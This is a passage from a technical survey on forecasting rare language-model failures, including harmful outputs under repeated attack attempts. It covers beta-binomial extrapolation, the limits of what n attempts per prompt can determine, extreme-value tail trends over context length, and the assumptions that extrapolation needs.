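With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the average failure rate is 9% per attempt, and the forecast share of prompts with no failures is 26% after 100 attempts, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000.

Earlier forecasters mostly fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates. Kazdan and colleagues object that the rates at different k come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated and unequal in size. A line fitted at small k can also follow a term that disappears at large k. On their data, some of these lines predicted success rates above 100%.

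Kazdan and colleagues also changed how testers allocate attempts. Each new attempt goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far (in a safety test, the fewest harmful outputs), with ties going to the prompt that has had the fewest attempts. When forecasting for a large number of attempts k, it hardly matters whether a prompt's chance of success per attempt, p, is 0.25 or 0.75, because the prompt will almost certainly succeed at least once either way. For a simpler estimator, they derived the best allocation when testers already know every p. It gives the most attempts to prompts with p = 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 for a forecast at k = 1,000.

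Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 recorded attempts per prompt, covering mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests. They forecast success rates at up to 1,000 attempts, using an average of between one and about 100 attempts per prompt. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The researchers add that on these datasets they could hardly separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from the benefit of the better fit.

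A test on artificial data, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, isolated the effect of adaptive allocation. With 256 attempts over 64 problems, the mean squared error at k = 1,000 was 0.000017 with equal allocation and 0.000006 with adaptive allocation. The adaptive figure corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0025 in the success rate, which is more than twice the share of problems that an even spread leaves unsolved after 1,000 attempts (0.001). The test was also favorable, because the even spread is itself a beta distribution (α = β = 1).

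Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a similar forecast on harmful outputs. They fitted the beta-binomial model to 100 attempts on each of the 159 HarmBench requests, multiplied the share of prompts that had produced no failures by (100/1,000)^α, and compared the result with the outcome of 1,000 attempts. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error in the attack success rate was 1.66 percentage points. Using each prompt's observed failure frequency as its true p gave an average error of 12.04 points, because this method assumes that a prompt with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail.

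Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low. The worst of these was 82.5%, when the true rate was 88.6%. In every combination, the attacks eventually succeeded on more than 70% of the requests, so the experiment supports the forecast for strong attacks on weakly defended models but gives little information about behavior that remains rare after 1,000 attempts.

### What n attempts per prompt determine

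These forecasts rely on the beta assumption for the values of p that the test can't measure. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited attempts on every prompt, the forecast converges to the value given by the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not be the true value. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) examines how much the data determine without any such assumption.

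Suppose a tester makes n attempts on each prompt and counts the failures, with so many prompts that the share with each count, from 0 to n, is known exactly. The share with c failures is the average of C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c) over all prompts. This expression contains no power of p above p^n when multiplied out, so the full set of shares carries exactly the same information as the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, which are the first n *moments* of the distribution of p.

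Expanding (1 − p)^k gives powers of p up to p^k, so R(k) depends on the first k moments of p. When k is at most n, the counts determine R(k). When k is larger, R(k) also depends on moments that the counts don't determine, and in general many values fit the data equally well, forming the *identified interval*. Adding prompts makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise but doesn't determine the next one.

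In the simplest case, each prompt is attempted once and 10% of attempts fail. If every prompt has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, 19% of prompts will fail at least once in two attempts. If a tenth of the prompts always fail and the others never do, 10% will. Testing more prompts once each would not distinguish these two cases, no matter how many were added.

Singh and Singh's main example sets a uniform distribution of p against a distribution with finite support, meaning one in which p takes only a few values. The method is Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral by a weighted sum over well-chosen points. Its two-point version puts half the prompts at p = 0.211 and half at p = 0.789. This distribution has the same first three moments as the uniform one, so with three attempts per prompt both give 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures on exactly a quarter of the prompts each. Beyond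 three attempts they diverge:

| Attempts per prompt | Prompts surviving, uniform p | Prompts surviving, two values of p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1.0% | one in 40 billion |

The uniform distribution gives a power law, while the two-point distribution eventually gives an exponential because none of its prompts has a p below 0.211. Singh and Singh use the same construction for 64 attempts per prompt, where 33 points are enough to match all the counts.

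Knowing the exponent of the power law would not be enough for a forecast either. In a second construction, again with 64 attempts, two smooth distributions have identical counts and the same exponent, but one leaves five times as many survivors as the other at large k. In a third construction, two smooth distributions have identical counts but different exponents.

In exceptional cases, the counts determine the answer. With four attempts per prompt, only the two-point distribution fits its counts, because the first four moments imply that the average of (p − 0.211)²·(p − 0.789)² is zero (using the unrounded values). That is possible only if every prompt has one of those two values. In general, a distribution concentrated on m values is the only one that fits its counts once n reaches 2m. But a tester with finitely many prompts can't establish that the moments satisfy such a condition exactly,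 and Singh and Singh warn against inferring it from a very narrow calculated range.

The psychologist F. M. Lord studied the underlying problem in the 1960s for tests in which each person answers only a few questions, according to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019). *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives a method that estimates the first t moments from t trials per individual and uses them to recover the whole distribution to within an average distance of order 1/t. That is accurate enough for most purposes but too coarse for extrapolation in k, because R(k) depends on how p is distributed near 1/k, which is smaller than 1/n.

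The barrier remains even if the distribution is required to be smooth. *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters* (Lee and Kennedy, 2026) studies how well any method can estimate the density of p at one point. When the number of trials is at most about the logarithm of the number of individuals, some different smooth densities produce exactly the same distribution of counts, and adding more individuals can't distinguish them.

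The theorem applies to prompts drawn at random from a larger population when only the pooled counts are kept. For a fixed list of prompts, each prompt's own count identifies its p in principle, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish 0.0001 from zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make a related distinction for average success rates. More attempts can make the average for a fixed benchmark arbitrarily precise, but they can't remove uncertainty about tasks that weren't sampled. A developer with a budget of 100,000 outputs therefore has to choose between 1,000 prompts with 100 attempts each, which cover the population better, and 100 prompts with 1,000 attempts each, which determine R(k) up to k = 1,000.

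The choice is unnecessary when the behavior is a fixed piece of text, because we can then calculate each p directly from token probabilities. From these we can calculate R(k) for any k, and the only error comes from sampling the prompts.

### Intervals from public data

To see how wide the identified intervals are in practice, Singh and Singh used a public dataset by Brown and colleagues with 10,000 attempts per task. They selected four combinations of a Llama 3 model and a set of mathematics or programming problems, each with between 127 and 140 tasks. They took each task's observed success frequency as its true p, computed what an unlimited number of such tasks would show at 16 or 64 attempts each, and then worked out every value of R(1,000) compatible with those counts. Here R(k) is the share of tasks still unsolved:

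| Tasks and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Interval from 16 attempts | Interval from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the upper end of the interval ranges from 1.5 times the lower end (CodeContests) to more than 2,600 times (MATH with the larger model). With 64 attempts, all four intervals are narrow, and the one for GSM8K is effectively a single point. This is because the model solved one GSM8K task only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other task more than 20% of the time, so the counts separate the hard task from the rest almost perfectly.

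Tasks with p between about 1/k and 1/n cause the trouble, because they rarely succeed in the test but often do within k attempts. The number of such tasks is a useful warning sign but doesn't determine the width of the interval. In an artificial example, Singh and Singh changed only the easy tasks, and the relative width of the interval varied by a factor of 28 at 16 attempts and by more than 10^16 at 64. This happens because the same n moments describe the easy and hard tasks together.

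These intervals assume that the counts are known exactly, but a real test of 130 tasks only gives estimates of them. Singh and Singh give a deliberately coarse confidence interval for real sample sizes. For GSM8K with 16 attempts per task, it typically runs from nearly zero to 4.3%.

They then fitted the beta-binomial model to the counts from 64 attempts. For this comparison, they added half a success to each task's total, so that a task with no successes in 10,000 attempts gets a p of about 1/20,000 instead of zero. On three of the four combinations, the forecast of the unsolved share was between 4.5% and 29% above the upper end of the 95% interval for the true value. On GSM8K, the forecast was 0.001%, at least 85 times too low. The beta distribution has a single smooth shape, which can't represent one very hard task among 126 easy ones.

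That last error looks small in terms of solved tasks, since the forecast was 99.999% and the true share was about 99.8%. But about 0.2% of tasks went unsolved, roughly 200 times the 0.001% that the forecast implied.

### From solved tasks to harmful outputs

The theorem applies to any binary outcome, so it holds for harmful outputs as well as solved problems. The widths in the table don't carry over to harmful outputs, because they depend on the distribution of p. In a safety test of a well-defended model, most prompts show no failures. Among the four combinations, CodeContests comes closest to this, with 87 of its 140 tasks unsolved after 10,000 attempts. Changing only the convention for tasks with zero successes moved its estimated unsolved share from 71.3% to 67.8%.

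Singh and Singh's coarse interval rests on a bound that anyone can compute by hand. Let q be the share of prompts with no failure in n attempts. For any larger k,

q^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ q.

The upper bound holds because a prompt that has failed once still counts as failed after more attempts. The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality, since R(k) is the average of ((1 − p)^n)^(k/n), and raising to a power above 1 is convex.

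Suppose 99% of prompts show no failure in 100 attempts. Ignoring sampling error, between 1% and 63% of prompts will show a failure within 10,000 attempts. The lower bound holds if 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. The upper bound, 1 − 0.99^100, holds if every prompt has the same chance of failure per attempt, about one in 10,000. If the 99% comes from a sample of 1,000 prompts, 990 of which showed no failure, allowing for sampling error at the 95% level widens the range to between 0.5% and 84%.

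The full counts narrow this range. In the first extreme case, each failing prompt fails 100 times out of 100, and in the second, nearly all of them fail exactly once, so a tester who kept the counts could rule out at least one extreme. But the counts can still provide little evidence for choosing between very different forecasts. A beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 9,900 leaves 99% of prompts without a failure after 100 attempts and implies that 50% will fail at least once within 10,000. A beta distribution with α = 0.01 and β = 58 also leaves 99% without a failure after 100 attempts, but implies that only 5% will fail within 10,000. In a test of 1,000 prompts with 100 attempts each, the first distribution would produce about 10 failures in total and the second about 17, spread in both cases over about ten prompts, so the tenfold difference in the forecast depends on about seven extra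 failures.

Harmful outputs are also hard to score, because a judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. After 100 attempts per prompt, it will have flagged only about 1% of safe prompts at least once, but after 10,000 attempts it will have flagged about 63%. Kazdan and colleagues note that the model of independent attempts with a fixed probability p excludes an attacker who reads each refusal and adapts the next attempt to it.

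### Reporting the forecast

The beta-binomial forecast has been accurate on held-out attempts, including harmful ones, which can make a bound as wide as 1% to 63% seem needlessly pessimistic. Singh and Singh accept this accuracy and don't claim to have refuted either power laws or beta-binomial forecasts. They argue that it supports predictions made under a stated model but doesn't show that the data determine the distribution of p near zero, so each forecast remains conditional on its model. Even with adaptive sampling, which puts more attempts into the hard prompts, a general forecast at large k still depends on the assumed shape of that distribution.

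This reply seems right, and the forecasts still have a practical use. Feng and colleagues' average error of 1.66 points is a reason to trust the method for similar attacks and models when k is ten times n. It is a much weaker reason when k is a thousand times n or when almost no prompt has failed yet.

Singh and Singh therefore propose that evaluators report three kinds of number separately. For k up to n, evaluators should give the direct estimate from the counts. For larger k, they should give the identified interval, or a confidence region that also allows for the limited number of prompts. They should put any forecast from a beta distribution or a power law beside that interval, labeled with its model and its record on held-out attempts. Evaluators can separate the numbers in the same way when they extrapolate across a covariate such as context length, though the bounds then need other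 assumptions.

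## Following a tail trend outside the observed range

To forecast failures at 256,000 tokens from tests at shorter lengths, an analyst usually lets the tail's parameters vary with context length, fits their trends inside the observed range, and extends those trends to the target length. Statisticians developed this approach for quantities such as wave heights, temperatures and insurance claims, not language model failures, so the developer's numbers below are hypothetical.

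### A tail that depends on a covariate

Let c be the covariate, u the threshold and x the *failure level*, the value of the risk measure at which the developer counts a query as a failure. A query can reach x only if it exceeds u, so the failure probability is the probability of exceeding u times the probability of then getting as far as x:

P(X > x | c) ≈ φ(c) · [1 + γ(c)(x − u)/σ(c)]^(−1/γ(c))

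Here φ(c) is the *exceedance rate*, the share of queries above the threshold at covariate value c. The other factor is the generalized Pareto tail, whose scale σ and shape γ now depend on c. When γ(c) = 0, this tail becomes the exponential tail exp(−(x − u)/σ(c)).

A forecast at a new value of c therefore needs trends in the exceedance rate, the scale and the shape. Holding one of them constant is also an assumption about its trend. Minkah and de Wet (2018), in *Constant versus Covariate Dependent Threshold in the Peaks-Over Threshold Method*, trace the idea of making scale and shape functions of covariates to Davison and Smith's 1990 work. Ewans and Jonathan (2022), in *Uncertainties in estimating the effect of climate change on 100-year return value*, fitted all three trends to simulated ocean storms. They estimated the exceedance rate from the number of storms above the threshold each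 year, and let the rate, scale and shape each change linearly over time.

The exceedance rate has the simplest effect, since doubling it doubles the failure probability, but extrapolating it can still give wrong results. If the rate were 1% at 4,000 tokens and 2% at 32,000, linear growth with length would give 10% at 256,000. Exponential growth would give 512%, which is impossible, so a curve that stays below 100%, such as the logistic, is safer.

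### Rival trends through the same two points

Suppose that 1% of queries exceed the threshold at every context length, that the failure level is 10 units above the threshold, and that the tail is exponential, with a scale of 1.0 at 4,000 tokens and 1.3 at 32,000. The failure probability would rise from about 0.5 in a million to 4.6 in a million over this observed range.

Going from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens takes three doublings. If the scale is linear in the logarithm of length, it grows by 0.1 per doubling and reaches 1.6 at 256,000 tokens, three doublings further on. The failure probability there is

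0.01 · exp(−10/1.6) ≈ 0.000019,

or about 2 in 100,000. If the scale is linear in length itself, it grows by 0.3 for every 28,000 tokens. The target is nine such steps from 4,000 tokens, so the scale reaches 3.7, and the failure probability is

0.01 · exp(−10/3.7) ≈ 0.00067,

or about 7 in 10,000.

Analysts also often fit the logarithm of the scale, because the scale then can't become negative. *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes* (2023) compares 46 generalized Pareto models that differ in their formulas for the log scale and the shape. For the developer, taking the log scale adds two more candidates that pass through the same two points:

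| Trend | Scale at 256,000 tokens | Failures per million queries at 16,000 | Failures per million queries at 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale linear in log length | 1.6 | 2.4 | 19 |
| Scale linear in length | 3.7 | 1.4 | 670 |
| Log scale linear in log length | 1.69 | 2.3 | 27 |
| Log scale linear in length | 10.6 | 1.3 | 3,900 |

The two trends in the scale itself differ by a factor of 1.7 at 16,000 tokens and by a factor of about 35 at the target. The trend in log length gives the higher risk between the two endpoints but the lower risk beyond 32,000 tokens, so a developer who picks the more cautious curve inside the observed range gets the less cautious forecast outside it.

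More testing at 16,000 tokens could in principle decide between them, because one predicts a scale of 1.20 there and the other 1.13. The standard error of an exponential scale is the scale divided by the square root of the number of exceedances. Even if the scales at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens were known exactly, it would take more than 1,000 exceedances, and therefore more than 100,000 queries at 16,000 tokens, for the difference of 0.07 to reach two standard errors.

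Choosing between the trends means making a claim about how length causes failures. Under a trend in log length, each doubling has the same effect, while under a trend in length, each added token does. Knowledge of the model can support one or the other, but the two fitted points give no reason to prefer either.

The two trends also give different answers to the developer's original question about the one-in-a-million query. For an exponential tail, setting the failure probability to 1/n and solving for x gives x = u + σ(c)·log(φ(c)·n). For n = 1,000,000, the trend in log length puts the query 14.7 units above the threshold, while the trend in length puts it 34 units above.

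The model in *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) needs only one trend. It multiplies the whole tail probability by a function of the covariates and keeps the shape constant, because the shape is the hardest feature of a tail to estimate. But the multiplier has to be the same at every high level, so the model can't fit the developer's example. In that example, the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than 5 units is about 3 times as high at 32,000 tokens as at 4,000. The ratio rises to 10 for 10 units and 100 for 20 units. A multiplier estimated near the threshold, where the two tails are equal, would miss this increase.

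### Why the shape is the riskiest trend to extend

Now fix the scale at 1.6 and let the shape at 256,000 tokens vary slightly around zero:

| Shape at 256,000 tokens | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.15 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| −0.1 | 5.5 in 10 million |
| 0 | 1.9 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 8 in 100,000 |

Changing the shape γ from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the estimated tail probability by a factor of about 140. Let z = (x − u)/σ be the distance from the threshold u to the failure level x in units of the scale σ, here 6.25. For a shape near zero, the logarithm of the tail probability is approximately −z + γz²/2. An error in the scale therefore changes the logarithm in proportion to z, while an error in the shape changes it in proportion to z². *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) shows the same pattern in temperatures. Shifting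 the whole distribution of yearly maxima raises the 10-year and 1,000-year extremes equally, but increasing the shape raises the rarest extremes most.

The shape γ is also hard to estimate. Its maximum-likelihood estimate has a variance of about (1 + γ)² divided by the number of exceedances, according to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026). With the ten exceedances expected here from 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.3, which is larger than the width of the range from −0.1 to 0.1.

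If the shape is the same at all lengths, the developer can pool the data, and 10,000 queries bring the standard error down to 0.1. If the shape has its own trend, there is nothing to pool. With separate estimates at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens and a trend in log length, the estimated shape at the target is

2·γ(32,000) − γ(4,000).

The variance of the extrapolated value is 4 + 1 = 5 times that of one estimate, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 500 exceedances at each of the two lengths, or 100,000 queries in total. If the trend is instead linear in length, the extrapolated value is 9·γ(32,000) − 8·γ(4,000), and the same 100,000 queries give a standard error of 0.54.

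Small real differences in the shape grow just as quickly. Suppose the scale is fixed and the shape is 0 at 4,000 tokens and 0.05 at 32,000. The trend in log length then gives a shape of 0.1 at the target, which raises the failure probability to 8 in 100,000. The trend in length gives a shape of 0.45 and raises the probability to 5 in 10,000. If the shape at 32,000 tokens is −0.05 instead, the probability is 5.5 in 10 million on the trend in log length and exactly zero on the trend in length. So a change of 0.05 in either direction, which is far too small for most tests to detect, can move the forecast between zero and 5 in 10,000.

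Errors in the scale and shape are also correlated, with a coefficient of about −0.7 when the shape is near zero, according to the covariance formula in *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010). A sample that makes the shape look too high tends to make the scale look too low. These errors partly cancel near the threshold, but not far out in the tail, where the shape has more influence. An analyst who combines separate intervals for the scale and shape will include pairs of values that the data make unlikely.

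### An endpoint below the failure level

The forecast is zero when the fitted tail ends below the failure level. With a scale of 1.6 and a shape of −0.2, the tail ends 1.6/0.2 = 8 units above the threshold, but the failure level is 10 units above it. At the same scale, a shape of −0.16 puts the endpoint at 10, and any lower shape gives a forecast of exactly zero.

Inside the observed range, a tail fitted by maximum likelihood can't end below an observed value, because that value would then have zero likelihood. At 256,000 tokens there are no observations to rule out an endpoint that is too low. The forecast of zero there results only from extrapolating two trends, and is not evidence that failures can't happen.

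Castro-Camilo, Huser and Rue (2021), in *Practical strategies for GEV-based regression models for extremes*, describe this problem for a tail model's lower bound, which also moves with the covariates. No theory guarantees that observations at a new covariate value will stay above the fitted bound, they point out. In practice, when one falls below it, analysts refit the whole model, and that single observation then largely determines the new estimates. Because the bound depends on the model's parameters, standard results for maximum likelihood don't apply, so *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data* (2025) proves separately that the estimates converge to the true parameters.

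One remedy is to restrict the shape. *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026) sets a lower limit on it that keeps the fitted tail valid for every combination of covariates in a range chosen in advance. The developer would have to include 256,000 tokens in that range. Even then, the limit only removes impossible answers and provides no information about the true shape at 256,000 tokens.

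### How the error grows with distance

For a straight line fitted to n measurements with equal standard errors s, the standard error of the line at a point c₀ is

SE(c₀) = s · √[1/n + (c₀ − c̄)²/Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²]

where the cᵢ are the covariate values of the measurements and c̄ is their mean. The 1/n is the uncertainty about the line's height at the center of the data. The other term comes from the uncertainty about its slope, and it takes over as c₀ moves away. Far from the data, the standard error grows almost in proportion to distance.

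Suppose the developer measures the scale at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. These are the standard errors of the fitted line, in multiples of s:

| Tokens | Line in log length | Line in length |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 64,000 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 128,000 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 256,000 | 2.1 | 11.2 |

The target is only one observed range beyond the data when measured in log length, but eight when measured in length. The covariate's scale therefore determines how far away the target is, and so how wide the interval looks.

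Suppose the four measured scales are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, each with a standard error of 0.05. This test is much better than the original because it uses about 500 exceedances at each length, or about 200,000 queries in total. The line in log length passes through all four points and gives a scale of 1.6 at the target, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 1.8. This interval corresponds to 8 to 39 failures per million queries.

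A least-squares line in length misses the four points by 0.02 to 0.04, which is less than the standard error of each measurement, so the developer has no grounds to reject it. It gives a scale of 3.56 at the target, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 4.7, or between 170 and 1,200 failures per million. The two intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong, and both may be.

This is possible because each interval is calculated as if the form of its trend were correct. The standard-error formula accounts for noise in the line's height and slope, but not for the possibility that the true trend isn't a straight line in the chosen covariate. Running more queries at the same four lengths would shrink both intervals, which at first would only make the disagreement clearer. Eventually we could tell which line fits better between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, but not whether the trend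 follows that line outside that range.

The developer could also average the two forecasts instead of choosing one. If the developer considers the two lines equally plausible beforehand and then weights them by how well they fit, the line in log length gets 69% of the weight and the line in length gets 31%. The average forecast is about 200 failures per million, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the line in length, which fits worse. Averaging at least shows that the form of the trend matters, but it covers only the forms the developer thought to include.

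A more flexible curve doesn't avoid the problem. Jones, Randell and colleagues (2018) found in *Statistics of extreme ocean environments* that splines and similarly flexible curves worked well for letting the scale and shape vary with wave direction. But direction is circular, so it has no edge to extrapolate past. Engelke and colleagues warn that where data are missing, as they are past an edge, flexible methods behave arbitrarily because they assume so little.

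*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) makes a similar point about forecasts of language models' training loss, which is an average and not a tail. Uncertainty about the fitted exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs. The paper's illustrative 90% band assumes a power law and a value for the floor, the loss that remains however large the model becomes. Estimating the floor from the same runs would add uncertainty.

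The observed trend may also not be real. Ewans and Jonathan used 700 years of simulated waves with no change in the forces that drive the climate. Their estimates of the 100-year wave height still varied by about 15% in either direction, depending on which stretch of about 50 years they analyzed. With ten exceedances in total, the developer's rise in scale from 1.0 to 1.3 would be well within the variation expected by chance.

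### Breaks in the trend

A trend can be real and correctly modeled within the observed range and still change beyond it. Suppose the scale grows by exactly 0.1 per doubling up to 32,000 tokens. If it then stops growing, the failure probability at 256,000 tokens is 4.6 in a million, the same as at 32,000. If it keeps growing at the same rate, the probability is 19 in a million. If growth triples to 0.3 per doubling after 64,000 tokens, the scale reaches 2.0 and the probability is 67 in a million. All three cases fit every measurement up to 32,000 tokens, however precise.

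Zhao and Ren note that changing the data distribution or the training procedure can alter both the slope and the floor of a loss curve, and they treat an exponent as describing one model family over the interval used for the fit. An extrapolated trend in context length could break in a similar way if the surrounding software starts summarizing old text once the input gets too long. Context length would still have the same name and units, but it would no longer measure the same condition.

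Curves can also level off. In *Changes over time in the 100-year return value of climate model variables*, Leach, Ewans and Jonathan (2025) fitted tail models to simulated weather from 2015 to 2100 and estimated changes up to 2125, 25 years past the last data. In one climate model with low emissions, the highest temperature on Earth each year seemed to approach a constant of about 320 kelvin. A straight line fitted to the earlier, rising part of such a series would overshoot the later values. The simulation ran long enough to show the levelling, but a developer whose tests stop at 32,000 tokens might not have reached the point where the trend levels off.

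### Thresholds that stop marking the tail

The generalized Pareto formula is justified only far out in the tail, so the threshold has to be high at every covariate value. A constant threshold may not stay high. If only 1% of queries exceed it at 4,000 tokens but 30% do at 256,000, most of the queries above it at 256,000 would be fairly ordinary for that length, and the formula could fit them badly.

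In simulations by Minkah and de Wet, a constant threshold performed well at covariate values where many observations exceeded it, but badly at one end of the range, where few did. No threshold method was best everywhere.

Many analysts therefore let the threshold vary, using quantile regression to estimate the level that a fixed share of observations exceeds at each covariate value. This keeps the exceedance rate constant, but the developer then has to extrapolate the threshold instead. Suppose the top-1% level rises by 1 unit between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. If the trend is linear in log length, the threshold rises by 2 units between 4,000 tokens and the target, which leaves the failure level only 8 units above it. With a scale of 1.6, the failure probability is then 0.01 · exp(−8/1.6), or about 7 in 100,000, compared with 2 in 100,000 for a fixed threshold. If the trend is linear in length,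 the threshold rises by 9 units and the probability is about 5 in 1,000.

Moving the threshold can also create a trend in the scale. Raising the threshold by d changes the scale from σ to σ + γd, even if the underlying tail stays the same. With a shape γ of 0.1, a rise of 2 units adds 0.2 to the scale. A scale trend estimated with a constant threshold therefore can't simply be combined with a moving threshold.

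The threshold is even harder to choose when the data mix different kinds of event. Off Madagascar, most of the storms in Ewans and Jonathan's data were ordinary, but the largest waves came from tropical cyclones, which occurred less than once a year. Three of the four thresholds they tried gave an estimated 100-year wave height of about 12 meters, and the other gave nearly 16. Only the two highest thresholds, where cyclones carried more weight, described the tail well. The lowest also gave about 12 meters, but it fitted the tail poorly, and they regard its agreement with the better fits as luck.

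The developer could face the same situation if a hidden group of failures is too rare to affect the fit at the tested lengths but makes up most of the top 1% at 256,000 tokens.

Thresholds are also harder to compare than trends. *An utopic adventure* notes that changing the threshold changes which observations enter the fit, so fits at different thresholds describe different data. It therefore fixes the threshold and the set of exceedances before comparing formulas for the scale and shape. A developer can rank trends the same way, but the ranking holds only for the chosen threshold.

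## Assumptions that allow prediction outside the observed range

We can add a function that is zero up to 32,000 tokens and rises or falls afterwards to any curve relating the developer's failure rate to context length. The new curve agrees with every measurement the developer could make inside the observed range, but at 256,000 tokens it can take any value from 0 to 1. Requiring the curve to be smooth doesn't help. The function that equals zero for t ≤ 0 and e^(−1/t) for t > 0 has continuous derivatives of every order, and multiplying it by a constant makes it rise as steeply as we like.

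Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) make the same point in terms of probability in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*. The distribution that produced the data defines how the response behaves only at covariate values that occur in it, so even unlimited data from that distribution leave the response at other values undetermined. Counts from repeated attempts per prompt at least confine the answer to an identified interval, but here the data do not rule out any value. Engelke and colleagues conclude that any statistical guarantee in a region without data requires an additional assumption.

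Fitting methods involve an assumption about what happens outside the observed range, even when their users don't state one. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts a constant beyond the last observation, while a linear regression continues its line. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) uses a cubic curve to show that neural networks that fit the same data almost perfectly can make quite different predictions outside its range.

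Shen and Meinshausen also define the *extrapolation uncertainty* of an assumption as the largest possible difference, within a distance δ of the observed range, between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree everywhere inside the range. It is zero for straight lines, 2Lδ for functions whose slope stays between −L and L, and infinite for functions that only have to be monotone.

### Monotonicity

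A developer might assume that the failure rate never falls as the context grows. A model that fails 1 in 10,000 times at 32,000 tokens would then fail at least that often at 256,000. This assumption sets no upper limit below 100% on the failure rate, so the developer can use it to conclude that a model is too risky for long contexts, but not that the model is safe enough.

The assumption could fail if a very long context made the model lose track of a harmful request, or if the surrounding software cut off old text. It also has to hold for the specific quantity being predicted. For example, at 4,000 tokens one query in 10,000 might always fail while the rest never do, and at 32,000 tokens every query might fail with probability 2 in 10,000. The average failure rate would then double, but Q(1,000,000) would fall from 1 to 0.0002.

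### Bounded slopes

To get an upper limit, the developer has to assume something about how fast risk can grow. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the slope outside the observed range stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it. Write f for the quantity to be forecast, x_max for the upper edge of the range, and m and M for the smallest and largest slopes. Then for any x beyond the edge,

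f(x_max) + m·(x − x_max) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x_max) + M·(x − x_max).

These limits can't be tightened without a further assumption, because some functions that satisfy the slope condition come arbitrarily close to each of them.

Let f be the base-10 logarithm of the average failure rate. Suppose f rose by between 0.2 and 0.5 with each doubling of context length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three more doublings would add between 0.6 and 1.5 to f, which multiplies the failure rate by about 4 to 32. A rate of 1 in 10,000 at 32,000 tokens would then become 4 to 32 in 10,000 at 256,000 tokens, provided that f never rises by more than 0.5 per doubling beyond the observed range. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit doubles each time the context length doubles, so after six doublings the range would be 16 to 1,000 in 10,000.

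Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint of the interval is the single estimate that minimizes the worst-case mean squared error. Here the midpoint is 1.05 on the log scale, or a factor of 11. Mean squared error treats underestimates and overestimates alike, so safety decisions should be based on the upper limit instead.

The prediction depends mostly on the proviso about steeper slopes. Suppose the three measured rises were 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. The slope would still be increasing at the edge of the measured range, exactly where the assumption requires it to stop increasing. If it keeps growing by 0.15 per doubling, the next three rises are 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95, and the failure rate grows by a factor of about 250. Pfister and Bühlmann allow for this case by stating their assumption for derivatives of any order, so the developer could bound the change in slope rather than the slope. The data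 up to 32,000 tokens are consistent with both versions of the assumption.

The choice between length and log length matters here too. With the same three rises, f grew by between 0.031 and 0.05 per 1,000 tokens from one tested length to the next. Applying those limits to the remaining 224,000 tokens gives a rise of 7 to 11 orders of magnitude, which is impossible for a rate that starts at 1 in 10,000. This rules out the version of the assumption that uses length, but it doesn't confirm the version that uses log length.

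Slopes are also harder to estimate than levels. With 19 failures at each length, the standard error is about 0.1 for each log rate and about 0.14 for the difference between neighboring lengths. A true slope of 0.35 throughout could easily produce measured slopes of 0.2 and 0.5, so the range of 4 to 32 might be due entirely to noise.

The bound applies to any function of the covariate, so Pfister and Bühlmann use it for quantiles as well as averages. But their proof that the estimated limits converge requires accurate estimates of the function and its slopes inside the observed range. A thousand prompts can provide those estimates for the median risk, but not for Q(1,000,000), which would first need a depth extrapolation at every tested length. The bound also requires a covariate along which the function has a slope. Pfister and Bühlmann allow categorical covariates only if no new category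 appears, so the bound can't be extended to a tool that was missing from the tests.

### Noise that acts before the response

In the usual regression model, Y = g(X) + η, the noise η is added after the function g has acted on the covariate X. The observations are then disturbed values of g inside the observed range and contain no information about g beyond it. Shen and Meinshausen study the alternative

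Y = g(X + η),

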